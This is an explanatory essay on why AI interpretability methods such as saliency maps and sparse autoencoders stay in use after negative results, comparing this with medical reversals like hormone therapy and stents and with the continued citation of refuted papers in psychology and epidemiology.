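# Why Interpretability and Safety Methods Stay in Use After Negative Results

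## What counts as a refuted method, and how a negative result reaches practice

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading the internal activity of language models, were worse than a much simpler method at spotting users with harmful intentions. Later that year the same team released a larger set of tools built on sparse autoencoders. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team hoped other researchers would find them useful.

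Those two acts may be consistent, but they belong to a wider pattern in which a method for explaining AI models or making them safer fails a published test and people keep using it. A negative result is a finding that a method does not do what its proponents claimed, or does it no better than a simpler one. A refuted method is one that strong evidence shows to fail at a stated purpose. The problem is much older than AI. Medical researchers have spent decades studying why doctors keep giving treatments that trials have overturned, and people who study science have tracked how researchers keep citing refuted papers.

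### Models, methods and baselines

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the function's outputs fit. Nobody sets the weights by hand, which is why Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an introduction for beginners, describes language models as "grown, not designed". DeepMind's newer tools, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), cover models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. When such a model processes a sentence, each layer computes a long list of intermediate numbers, the model's internal activity, and passes it to the next layer. This activity changes with every word, while the weights stay fixed.

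A researcher with a copy of the model can print out every weight and all of the activity but will learn little from them about why the model behaves as it does. Interpretability methods are meant to show how or why a trained model produces its outputs. For a toy model whose output is 3 times the first input minus the second, the pair (3, −1) is a complete explanation. Real networks can't be summarized this way, so interpretability methods offer other kinds of explanation. Attribution methods score each part of an input by its importance to the output, and for an image the scores make a heat map, or saliency map. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the internal activity as a few active "features" from a large dictionary, ideally features that a person can name.

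Proponents of a safety method instead make a claim about behaviour. They say the method stops a model from doing something harmful, or catches the model or the user trying to. Some methods belong to both groups, such as a monitor that reads a model's internal activity.

To judge either sort of method, researchers compare it with a baseline, meaning a simpler or older method for the same job. In the DeepMind study the baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one given property in the model's activity. Without a baseline, it is hard to know what a good score is worth. (The attribution literature also uses "baseline" for something unrelated, a reference input such as an all-black image. "Reference input" is the clearer name.)

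### Four ways to refute a method

A method can fail a test of what it is meant to do. A heat map that explains a model's decision should depend on what the model has learned, which is stored in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed.

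A negative result can also show that a simpler method does as well, as the linear probe did. Sometimes the simpler method is a deliberately weakened version of the original. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of their autoencoders at random values. These versions scored 0.87 on a measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores cannot show that an autoencoder has learned anything meaningful. This counts against the method only to the extent that those scores were the evidence for it.

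A proof can show that a method cannot deliver what its users want. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods with two properties that their designers had advertised as virtues:

- Completeness: the scores for one input add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output on the reference inputs.
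- Linearity: where a model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have got alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common attribution methods, have both properties. Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly increasing one input feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that infinitely many pairs of models receive identical scores yet respond quite differently to that change. The user therefore cannot tell from the scores which model they have, and in general can do no better than guess. One group of medical researchers had taken near-zero scores as a sign that certain eligibility rules for a clinical trial made no difference to patients' survival, but a near-zero score does not justify that conclusion.

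The theorem applies only to sufficiently rich classes of models, which include neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. It rules out a worst-case guarantee, one that covers every model in the class, so the methods could still work on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated this objection and also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, where they again found failures.

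A journal can also retract the paper behind a method. In March 2020 a group that included Rob Knight of the University of California San Diego published a machine-learning test that seemed to recognise cancers from traces of microbial DNA. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues re-analysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* and found that errors in the genome database and the software had caused millions of false detections. The species that mattered most for identifying one adrenal cancer was a shrimp virus. Knight's group published a defence in February 2024. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper that June, with the agreement of all its authors, after it had received 610 citations and helped to launch a company (Retraction Watch, *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article*, 2024).

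A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. Many editors take their criteria from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which revised them in 2025. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the grounds, which include clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, plagiarism, duplicate publication and undisclosed conflicts of interest. Retraction and refutation therefore only partly overlap. A paper retracted for plagiarism may describe a method that works. If the original experiments were sound and the method later loses to a simpler one, an editor has no grounds for retraction, and the paper stays in print without a notice. Most negative results that matter for AI methods are probably of this kind.

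Retraction can be slow even when the grounds are clear. COPE asks for a notice "as soon as possible", and for an interim "expression of concern" when an investigation will take months. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, Andrew Grey, a researcher whose complaints have led to many retractions, calls the advice on timing too vague because a notice can appear many months after the decision to retract.

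### Refuted for one purpose, useful for another

Adebayo and colleagues judge an explanation method by whether it suits a particular task. Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. If a task depends on something the method ignores, the method is wrong for that task. They compare the maps that failed their tests with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture. An edge detector is a good tool for that purpose, but it cannot help anyone debug a classifier because it doesn't use the model.

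The point has more bite for sparse autoencoders, because their users want several different things from them. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and separated four claims that researchers tend to run together:

| Claim | What it asserts |
| --- | --- |
| Recoverability | The method finds the structure that is really there, where someone has specified that structure |
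| Semantic interpretability | The description of a feature predicts when the feature will be active, or what it will do |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation picks out computations that the original model uses |
| Behavioural utility | The method succeeds at a stated practical task |

An edit can successfully control a model and still suggest a false explanation of how the model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answer by editing its activity along one direction. The model had not been using that direction to reach its answers, although the result seemed to prove that it had. The direction combined two components, one that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried a signal from the first to the second, along a route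 the model had not been using.

"Refuted for this purpose" is a narrower claim than "useless", and Smith and colleagues rejected the broader claim outright. The distinction is easy to abuse, because someone whose method has failed at one job can always name another that nobody has tested. The claim that a method is still useful for exploration needs its own test against its own baseline. Smith and colleagues were fairly careful about this. They reported that autoencoders had helped them find flaws in their data, but added that simpler methods might have found the same flaws.

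### The four steps

Even if a negative result is correct and concerns the purpose people care about, practice changes only after someone publishes the result and the method's users notice it, accept it, and act on it.

The scheme adapts one from medicine. Pathman and others proposed in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996) that a doctor who follows a guideline must first become aware of it, then agree with it, decide to adopt it, and adhere to it at the appropriate times. They sent questionnaires about two vaccine recommendations to 3,014 American family doctors and paediatricians, and about two thirds replied.

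| Share of doctors who | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Newer whooping cough vaccine for later doses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| knew of the recommendation | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| agreed with it | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| adopted it | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| adhered to it | 30.1% | 35.2% |

Nearly all the doctors had heard of the guideline, and about a third followed it. For hepatitis B, more doctors had adopted the recommendation than agreed with it, and 11% had adopted it without agreeing. A researcher may do the reverse, accepting that a method fails but still using it because colleagues expect it or the software is already installed.

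Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, reviewed 11 studies of this kind, covering 29 recommendations. They found losses at every step and a median adherence of 34%. For drug recommendations, the largest loss came between adopting the advice and adhering to it, while for advice on medical management it came between hearing the advice and agreeing with it. Dividing the process into steps is useful in practice because publicising a result more doesn't help with people who have heard it and disagree.

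Pathman's model may not fully carry over to negative results. Most such guidelines are about getting doctors to start doing something, and getting them to stop may be different. The model also begins with a guideline that already exists, whereas a negative result may never be published. Publication is therefore a separate step here, and adoption and adherence are combined into the last step.

### What researchers can measure at each step

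Measuring how many negative results get published requires a list of the studies researchers started, including those they never published. Medicine has clinical trial registers for this, but machine learning has no general equivalent, so a failed experiment that goes unpublished leaves no record. Citations of the refuting paper give a rough measure of how many researchers noticed it. To measure acceptance, someone has to read the sentences around each citation of the refuted paper and record whether the citing author endorses the refuted claim, disputes it or shows no sign of knowing about the refutation. Surveys can measure both notice and acceptance.

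Medicine measures use better than the other steps by which a negative result reaches practice. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) found 39 studies that tracked what happened to a practice after evidence against it appeared. Thirty of them used large administrative databases or clinical registries, which record what doctors prescribed or did. The nearest substitutes in machine learning are download counts, public code and the methods sections of papers.

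Citation counts are the easiest of these to get and to misread. Gihawi and colleagues cited the withdrawn cancer paper to refute it, Knight's group cited it to defend it, and a third group built a 2022 article on predicting patient outcomes from its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew that article in *Retraction Note* after they re-ran the analysis and could not reproduce their results. All three citations add equally to a citation count, though only the last shows outsiders relying on the paper. The count also misses people who use a method but never write about it, such as an engineer who calls an attribution method from a software library.

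### Why medicine, and where the comparison strains

Medicine has names for the events in question and has counted them. A medical reversal is a trial finding that an established treatment is no better than, or is worse than, an earlier or lesser standard of care. De-adoption is giving up a practice after it has been in use. (The vocabulary is less settled than this suggests: Niven and colleagues counted 43 terms for the process.)

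The largest count of reversals shows how much work it takes to classify a practice as reversed. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* covered 3,017 reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. It excluded 1,373 that tested novel practices and searched the rest for established practices that had failed to beat older or lesser care. After dropping 19 cases that a later systematic review contradicted, it counted 396 reversals, which is 13% of all the trials and about a quarter of those that tested something already in use. The rate for medicine as a whole may well differ, since editors of leading journals choose which trials to publish. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the 396; for the others, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

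AI researchers rarely have evidence even that good. Medical researchers can count deaths, and few people dispute that fewer deaths are better. Smith and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders have no ground truth, because nobody has a list of the "true" features inside a language model. Defenders of an AI method can therefore reject the test along with the result, often with some justification. But the tests take fewer resources than a medical trial. Adebayo and colleagues designed theirs to be easy to run, and a sceptic can repeat them with a computer and a trained model.

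The larger difference is at the last step, where medicine has regulators and payers who can act when doctors do not. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 under an accelerated scheme, then withdrew that approval in November 2011 after later trials failed to show that it lengthened patients' lives. No agency licenses heat maps or sparse autoencoders, and no insurer can refuse to pay for them. Whether people drop a refuted AI method depends on the researchers who use it, the reviewers who judge their papers, and whoever maintains the software.

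## How medicine drops treatments that trials have refuted

The withdrawal of Avastin's approval was unusual. Doctors can still use most treatments that trials have refuted, so how quickly practice changes depends largely on them and their patients. Researchers have measured this by counting prescriptions and operations before and after well-known trials. Prescriptions for one hormone pill fell by two thirds within a year, but English hospitals were fitting just as many heart stents twelve years after a major trial's negative result as before it.

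### How often trials overturn established practice

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) lists 396 reversals drawn from trials published in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. The researchers counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside research, even if it was not widespread. They found 1,644 trials of such practices, set aside 1,229 with positive or inconclusive results, and checked the remaining 415 against systematic reviews. Drugs made up a third of the final list and procedures a fifth.

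A treatment failed if the trial missed its main goal, or if patients did no better than under older or lesser care on an outcome such as survival or quality of life. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one could count as a reversal if it did no better than the cheaper one.

Prasad and colleagues had already reviewed the *New England Journal* for 2001 to 2010 in *A decade of reversal* (2013). According to Niven and colleagues' summary, 363 of the 1,344 original articles re-examined an established practice, and 146 of those (40%) contradicted it. The comparable share in the later review is 24%. Prasad worked on both reviews and the methods were similar, but the earlier one covered a single journal and included studies other than randomised trials. The share varies too much with the choice of journals and articles to be a fixed rate for medicine.

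These counts don't measure what share of all medical practice is wrong. *Identifying Medical Reversals* (Bolder, 2019) gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate. One review of 3,000 practices had rated half of them as of unknown effectiveness, and multiplying that half by Prasad's 40% suggests that 20% of current practice will eventually be reversed. This works only if the practices that researchers test are a fair sample of those they have not tested. They probably aren't, since researchers have more reason to test a practice that somebody already doubts. The counts also give a rare operation the same weight as a pill that millions of people take.

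### Hormone therapy after 2002

*Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (2024) reports that about 27% of postmenopausal American women took hormones in 1999. Many took them for more than hot flushes, because doctors and patients assumed that the pills would also reduce heart disease and dementia, according to the broadcaster OPB in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). In July 2002 the researchers running the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large randomised trials, reported that oestrogen combined with progestin carried cardiovascular and other risks.

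Pharmacies had been filling about 90 million hormone prescriptions a year. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) found that prescriptions for Prempro, the main combined pill, fell by 66% between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains oestrogen alone, fell by 33%, although the July results concerned the combination. *Changes in U.S. prescribing patterns of menopausal hormone therapy, 2001-2003*, a study of visits to doctors, also found large declines for both kinds of therapy, with no significant difference between them after adjusting for patients' characteristics.

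The decline continued for years. By early 2020 under 5% of postmenopausal women were taking hormones, and use had fallen by 31 percentage points among those aged 52 to 64. Yet the trials had refuted hormones only as a way of preventing chronic disease, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues classify the reversal accordingly. Hormones are still the treatment of choice for menopausal symptoms. Many women who might have taken them for symptoms seem to have gone without, so the abandonment was fast but also went too far.

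Correcting that has taken much longer. HealthDay's *2007 to 2023 saw decline in menopausal hormone therapy use* (2026) reports that use among insured American women aged 40 and over fell from 4.4% in 2007 to 1.7% in 2023. The Mayo Clinic researchers had expected a rebound as awareness of menopause grew, and one may now have begun. *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (Sarnak, 2026) describes records of 103,488 patients at Johns Hopkins, where prescribing ranged from 18 to 28 per 1,000 patients through 2024 and reached 61 per 1,000 in early 2026. The rise started before November 2025, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would remove its most serious warning from the drugs. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy* thought that the old warnings had overstated the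 risks, but that the agency was now exaggerating the benefits for other conditions.

### Stents after 2007

Stable angina is chest pain during exertion, when narrowed arteries cannot supply the heart with enough blood. A cardiologist can open the artery with a balloon and usually leaves a small tube, called a stent, to keep it open. In the COURAGE trial, published in April 2007, researchers randomly assigned 2,287 patients with stable angina to medicines alone or to medicines plus this procedure. The two groups had about the same rates of death and heart attack.

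In *Comparative Effectiveness Research, COURAGE, and Technological Abandonment*, Howard and Shen (2011) counted procedures before and after the COURAGE trial. They grouped together all patients without a heart attack or unstable angina, the more dangerous form that can occur at rest, because hospitals seldom record stable angina as a diagnosis.

| Hospitals | Stable angina and similar, 2006 | 2008 | Change | Heart attack or unstable angina, 2006 and 2008 |
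| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven US states | 74,000 | 57,000 | −23% | 79,000 and 72,000 |
| US Veterans Administration | 15,800 | 14,100 | −11% | 4,500 and 4,800 |
| England | 36,000 | 36,000 | 0% | 20,000 and 24,000 |

COURAGE accounted for only part of the American decline. In September 2006 a conference paper had raised fears about the safety of drug-coated stents, and demand fell for a while among all kinds of patient, though later research contradicted the paper. That may be why procedures in the seven states also fell by 9% among emergency patients, whom COURAGE had excluded. Subtracting that 9%, a crude adjustment, leaves about 14 of the 23 percentage points attributable to COURAGE. Howard and Shen's published version of the study, *Trends in PCI Volume after Negative Results from the COURAGE Trial* (2014), used three states, added outpatient procedures, and found a fall of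 17%. Healio (2014) reported another team's finding of a 25% fall across 67 hospital regions.

England is harder to explain. Howard and Shen suggest that a shift away from stents might have shortened waiting lists without changing the number of operations. Waits for stable patients did fall, from 53 days to 37, but waits for emergency patients fell by about as much. If waiting lists had been masking a shift, the number of operations should still have fallen eventually. But Rashid, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Rates of Elective Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in England and Wales*, counted 30,823 procedures for stable angina in 2006 and 34,103 in 2019. The share of these patients who had no angina symptoms rose from about 5% to more than 9%.

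Some continued use was defensible. COURAGE found that stents did not reduce deaths or heart attacks, but patients who received them did get relief from their symptoms sooner, although quality of life was the same in both groups after three years. An audit of American hospitals in 2009 and 2010, which Howard and Shen cite, rated half of the procedures for stable angina as appropriate, 38% as uncertain and 12% as inappropriate. In 2017 a British trial, ORBITA, tested whether stents relieved symptoms by comparing them with a placebo procedure. Patients who received a stent did not get significantly more relief or exercise significantly longer than those who had the placebo. Rashid and colleagues found no change in stent use over the following year, even in the five hospitals that had recruited patients for ORBITA.

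### Knees, spines and heart rhythm

In 2002 Moseley and colleagues reported that arthroscopy, a keyhole operation to clean out the joint, worked no better than a sham operation for arthritic knees. Over the next two years, according to studies that Howard and Shen review, its use for osteoarthritis fell slightly in England and Ontario, but its use for other knee diagnoses rose. Surgeons may have been treating different patients, or they may have been recording a different diagnosis for the same ones. Anyone who tracks a refuted practice under a single label can mistake relabeling for abandonment.

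Vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a broken vertebra, did no better than a sham procedure in two trials in 2009. Luetmer and Kallmes, whose study Niven and colleagues include, found that doctors then referred fewer patients for it, but a larger share of those referred had the procedure. The referring doctors may have acted on the trials while the specialists who did the injections did not. The share may also have risen because doctors had stopped referring doubtful cases.

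The history of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, is more about why doctors resist testing a treatment at all. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats, and those patients are more likely to die suddenly. Flecainide suppresses the extra beats, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed it to save lives. The extra beats were a surrogate measure, a stand-in that is easier to observe than the outcome people care about. Researchers in the CAST trial, which reported early results in 1989 and full ones in 1991, found that the drug suppressed the beats but that patients who took it were more likely to die. According to Bolder, many cardiologists had been so sure of the drug that they refused to let their patients take part. Specialists now advise against flecainide for people with coronary artery disease.

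### What separates fast from slow

The history of hormone therapy suggests that doctors respond faster to evidence of harm than to evidence that a treatment does nothing. In 1998, a trial found that combined hormones did not prevent heart attacks in women who already had heart disease. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative reported that combined hormones caused harm. One of the studies that Niven and colleagues collected found that use fell less after the 1998 trial than after the 2002 one. However, the later trial studied healthy women, who were most of the users, so the harm finding may not fully explain the larger drop.

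Across their whole review, the difference is slight. Use declined in 25 of 27 studies of harmful practices and 9 of 11 studies of ineffective ones. Nine of the 27 concerned drugs that had left the market, which nearly guaranteed a decline, and without them the figure is 16 of 18. These tallies also count any decline, however small. Some harmful drugs stayed in use despite warnings. An FDA warning about cisapride, a stomach drug, had no effect on prescribing, and reports of injuries from the diet drug fenfluramine did not change its use before it was withdrawn. In both cases the evidence was weaker than a randomised trial, so harm may speed abandonment only when the proof is strong and well publicised. Negative results about interpretability methods seldom include even weak evidence of harm. A misleading heat map may well hurt someone, but nobody counts such cases the way trial staff count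 strokes.

Having a substitute probably makes it easier for doctors to stop using a treatment once they want to, without doing much to make them want to. When doctors gave up alpha-blockers for high blood pressure, they prescribed more of other blood-pressure drugs, and when they cut back on nesiritide for heart failure, they turned to an older class of heart drug. But stent use declined only modestly, even though the substitute was a set of cheap medicines that most cardiologists already prescribed. Hormone use collapsed, even though there was no equally good replacement for hot flushes.

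Cardiologists themselves expected payment to drive the use of stents. In 2011 Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, paid a doctor $873 for inserting a stent and about $54 for an office visit to manage medicines. Patients on medicines make several visits, so the gap in income is smaller than it looks. William Boden, who led the COURAGE trial, predicted that "what's going to continue to drive practice is reimbursement."

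The usage figures do not support Boden. Procedures fell most in ordinary American hospitals, where many cardiologists earn a fee for each one, and least in the Veterans Administration and in England, where cardiologists draw salaries. Howard and Shen also compared 543 American hospitals and found no significant difference in the response by ownership, teaching status or business ties with doctors. High-dose chemotherapy with a stem cell transplant for breast cancer, an elaborate hospital treatment, declined rapidly after negative trials. The comparison with England is imperfect, because English hospitals had less excess to cut, with 169 procedures for stable patients per 100,000 people aged 45 and over in 2006, against 274 in the seven states. England had also begun paying hospitals, though not doctors, for each admission in 2002. Still, payment seems to better explain how much of a treatment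 a country uses than how fast its doctors give it up. The Lown Institute's *More heart specialists, more low-value stents* fits this view. The institute, a think tank that campaigns against overtreatment, found 2.6 low-value procedures per 1,000 Medicare patients in the American regions with the fewest stent specialists and 7.9 in those with the most.

Visible improvement in patients is a better-supported explanation for why refuted treatments stay in use. People tend to seek treatment when their pain is at its worst, and many will feel better some weeks later whatever the doctor does. This happens to some degree with angina, arthritic knees and broken vertebrae, so surgeons who treat them see many grateful patients. Only a comparison with a sham procedure can show how much of the improvement the operation caused. In the COURAGE trial, where patients knew which treatment they had received,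 those with stents at first reported more relief from angina, but the advantage had gone after five years, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Making Sense of ORBITA and ISCHEMIA*.

A device can also seem to work because the event it guards against is rare. Anaesthetists use the bispectral index monitor to stop patients from waking during surgery, which happens to one or two in every thousand. An anaesthetist with a useless monitor would still see at least 998 patients in a thousand sleep through. Trials in 2008 and 2011, which together included about 8,000 high-risk patients, found the monitor no better than measuring the anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath. Bolder reports that anaesthetists at one large Boston hospital were still using it on about 53% of surgical patients in 2013 and 2014. The monitor may have some other value, since patients wake a few minutes sooner after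 surgery when it is used.

Hormone therapy does not fit so well here. It relieved women's hot flushes, and they could feel that relief every day, but they gave the therapy up. Fear of cancer and stroke apparently outweighed the benefit.

Trust in a mechanism mattered most before the trials, when it made them seem unnecessary or even unethical. Flecainide's defenders had little left to argue once CAST had measured deaths, because preventing deaths was the whole reason for suppressing the extra beats. With stents, by contrast, the cardiologist can see the narrowing on a screen and then see it gone. Cardiologists jokingly call the urge to open any visible blockage the "oculostenotic reflex", and the catheter is often already in place from the diagnostic scan. A trial that finds no reduction in heart attacks does not contradict what the cardiologist saw, so a cardiologist can accept the result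 and still feel that the procedure must be doing some good. Korznikov and colleagues similarly complain that the usual scores for sparse autoencoders can look good whether or not the features mean anything.

### What keeps practices in place

Doctors cannot easily find out for themselves that a treatment has failed. Howard and Shen point out that outcomes vary so much between patients that one doctor's experience is weak evidence of whether a treatment works, and that a hospital specialist may never see the patient again. They also cite professional identity, because specialties form around particular technologies and a doctor whose career rests on a procedure may be slow to give it up, even when paid a salary. This would be consistent with the English figures, although nobody has tested it in England.

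Niven and colleagues reviewed research on de-adoption, the dropping of established medical practices, and found more discussion than evidence about why practices persist. Of the 109 publications in their review, 51 mentioned barriers to dropping a practice, but the review does not rank the barriers. They divide the barriers into scientific ones, such as weak or missing evidence, and historical, political, social and economic ones. They expect that ending an established practice will require closer study of both kinds than introducing a new one.

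Fragile practices may often originate in observational research, in which doctors compare patients who happened to receive a treatment with patients who did not. Sixteen publications in their data gave the original reason for adopting the practice, and in ten of them it was observational research. Hormone therapy had entered preventive medicine on this kind of evidence.

Publication alone often had some effect. Use fell in 23 of the 26 studies that followed a practice nobody had deliberately tried to discourage. That is more encouraging than the history of stents in England, but researchers choose which practices to follow, and they may favor those refuted by famous trials over those whose trials few doctors noticed. Declines were most consistent where someone had intervened, for example by taking a drug off the market.

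Niven and colleagues also warn that doctors are likely to return to a practice they are used to, knowingly or not, unless someone plans to prevent it. They cite only a popular book about habits for this, so the claim is better treated as a conjecture. They had little else to cite, since only two of the 109 publications dealt with how to keep doctors from returning to a practice they had dropped.

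## How refuted papers go on being cited

Counts of prescriptions and operations show what doctors do after a negative trial, but many refuted claims never lead to a prescription. The best record of their use is the papers that cite them. Researchers who have studied these citations in epidemiology, psychology and economics disagree about whether a failed replication (a repeat of a study that does not find the original effect) lowers a paper's citations by about a seventh or hardly at all. They agree that most of the citations continue. Researchers who read the citing papers usually found no mention of the contrary evidence.

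### Vitamin E, beta-carotene and oestrogen

In 1993 two large observational studies reported that people who took vitamin E had roughly 40% fewer heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. HOPE, a large randomised trial published in January 2000, found no benefit. Its results were compatible with anything from a 5% reduction to a 16% increase in risk. By 2004 a pooled analysis of trials had found that high doses slightly raised the risk of death.

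In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis sampled papers from 1997, 2001 and 2005 that cited either of the 1993 studies. They read the sentences around each citation and rated the stance of 165 papers towards vitamin E.

| Year of citing paper | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
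| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

The number of citations fell too. By 2006 the two studies were receiving 20% as many citations as in 1997, compared with an average of 55% for papers from the same journal and year. But half of the papers still citing the studies in 2005 supported the claim, so citation counts alone would make medicine seem to have corrected itself better than it had.

Authors who cite an original study probably think better of it than most researchers do. Tatsioni and colleagues therefore also sampled 29 papers from 2005 that cited the HOPE trial. Twelve were unfavourable to vitamin E, 11 equivocal and six favourable.

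Papers that mentioned the trial were much less often favourable. Among the papers from 2001 and 2005 that cited the 1993 studies, 10 of the 44 that also cited HOPE were favourable, compared with 50 of the 68 that did not. (These counts come from the breakdown by stance. The article's text gives a higher number citing HOPE, which does not fit its own odds ratios.) This doesn't show that the trial changed anyone's mind, since a believer in vitamin E had a reason to leave it out. Papers in general medical journals were also less often favourable than those in specialist ones, at five of 25 compared with 96 of 140 over all three years.

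Defenders of vitamin E argued that the trials had used a synthetic form of the vitamin or the wrong dose, or had not made sure that patients took it with a fatty meal, which helps the body absorb it. They also argued that the patients were already too ill to benefit, or that the trials should have lasted more than five years. Tatsioni and colleagues accept that some of these points may be valid, but also see in them signs of "a belief that is defended at all cost". Each argument could be tested, but a defender can always find another difference between a trial and the conditions under which the treatment is supposed to work.

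Two other claims were also still cited favourably after trials contradicted them. A 1981 review had suggested that beta-carotene prevents cancer, but trials in the mid-1990s found no benefit, and two of them found more lung cancer. In 1996 an observational study reported a 60% lower risk of Alzheimer's disease in women who took oestrogen, but a 2004 Women's Health Initiative trial found no protection and some signs of harm. In 2006, 10 of the 16 papers that cited the beta-carotene review were still favourable to the claim, as were 29 of the 47 that cited the oestrogen study.

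### Four psychology findings after large replications

When a trial contradicts an observational study, defenders of the study can point to many differences between the two. A replication gives them fewer differences to point to, because it follows the original procedure as closely as possible. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) tracked citations of four well-known findings that groups of laboratories had jointly failed to reproduce.

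| Finding | Original study | Replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ego depletion: self-control weakens with use | 67 people, effect 2.05 | 2,141 people, effect 0.04 |
| Facial feedback: a forced smile makes cartoons seem funnier | 92 people, effect 0.82 | 2,124 people, effect 0.03 |
| Money priming: reminders of money raise support for free markets | 30 people, effect 0.80 | 6,333 people, effect 0.01 |
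| Flag priming: seeing the US flag shifts people's politics to the right | 70 people, effect 0.50 | 4,896 people, effect 0.01 |

The effects are in standard deviations, except for facial feedback, where they are points on a rating scale. Hardwicke and colleagues classified 604 citing papers, from the year before each replication up to 2019. They skipped the year of the replication because authors with papers already in press could hardly have taken the result into account.

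For facial feedback, the share of favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and the unfavourable share rose from zero to 7%. For the 1998 paper that introduced ego depletion, the favourable share went from 79% to 77%, and yearly citations rose from 191 in 2015 to 199 in 2019. Only about a fifth of the papers citing it also cited the replication, and that share was no higher in 2019 than in 2017. Over the same period, the share of facial feedback citations that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41%, so news of that replication seems to have spread.

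The one clear exception was a much less famous 2014 study, cited only 36 times in all, from which the ego depletion replication had borrowed its computerised procedure. More than 88% of the papers that cited this study after the replication appeared also cited the replication. Many of their authors probably knew of the 2014 study only because of the replication.

### Whether a failed replication lowers the citation count

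In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published attempts to replicate 100 psychology experiments. Fewer than 40 of the attempts succeeded. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, analysed citations to 98 of the original papers, all from 2008. A failed replication reduced citations to the original paper by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, which von Hippel could not distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, looked at 95 of the replications and also found little sign that citations responded to the results.

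Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, combined 41 of the psychology papers with 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had received an average of 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The gap existed before the replications appeared and did not change significantly afterwards. Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers relax their standards for interesting results, so the papers people most want to cite are less reliable, though they say they cannot test this with their data.

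In a 2024 blog post named after the paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that the press release misreported a difference between two averages as a multiple when it said that papers which fail to replicate are cited "153 times more". Gelman and Carol Ting, the reader who wrote to him about the paper, also object to classifying papers as replicable or not by whether a single repeat reached statistical significance. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tried a graded measure, the size of the effect in the replication relative to the original, the link with citations was only marginally significant. They also acknowledge that the gap is small and not significant when the analysis covers all the psychology replications and no others. A gap that existed before the replications cannot be a response to them, so the lack of any change afterwards and the 12% are more useful for judging self-correction.

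Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a more hopeful answer by comparing papers with their own past. They collected 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and modelled how citations usually rise and fall as such papers age. After the failed replication, the papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the 24.1 the model predicted, and the shortfall grew with time.

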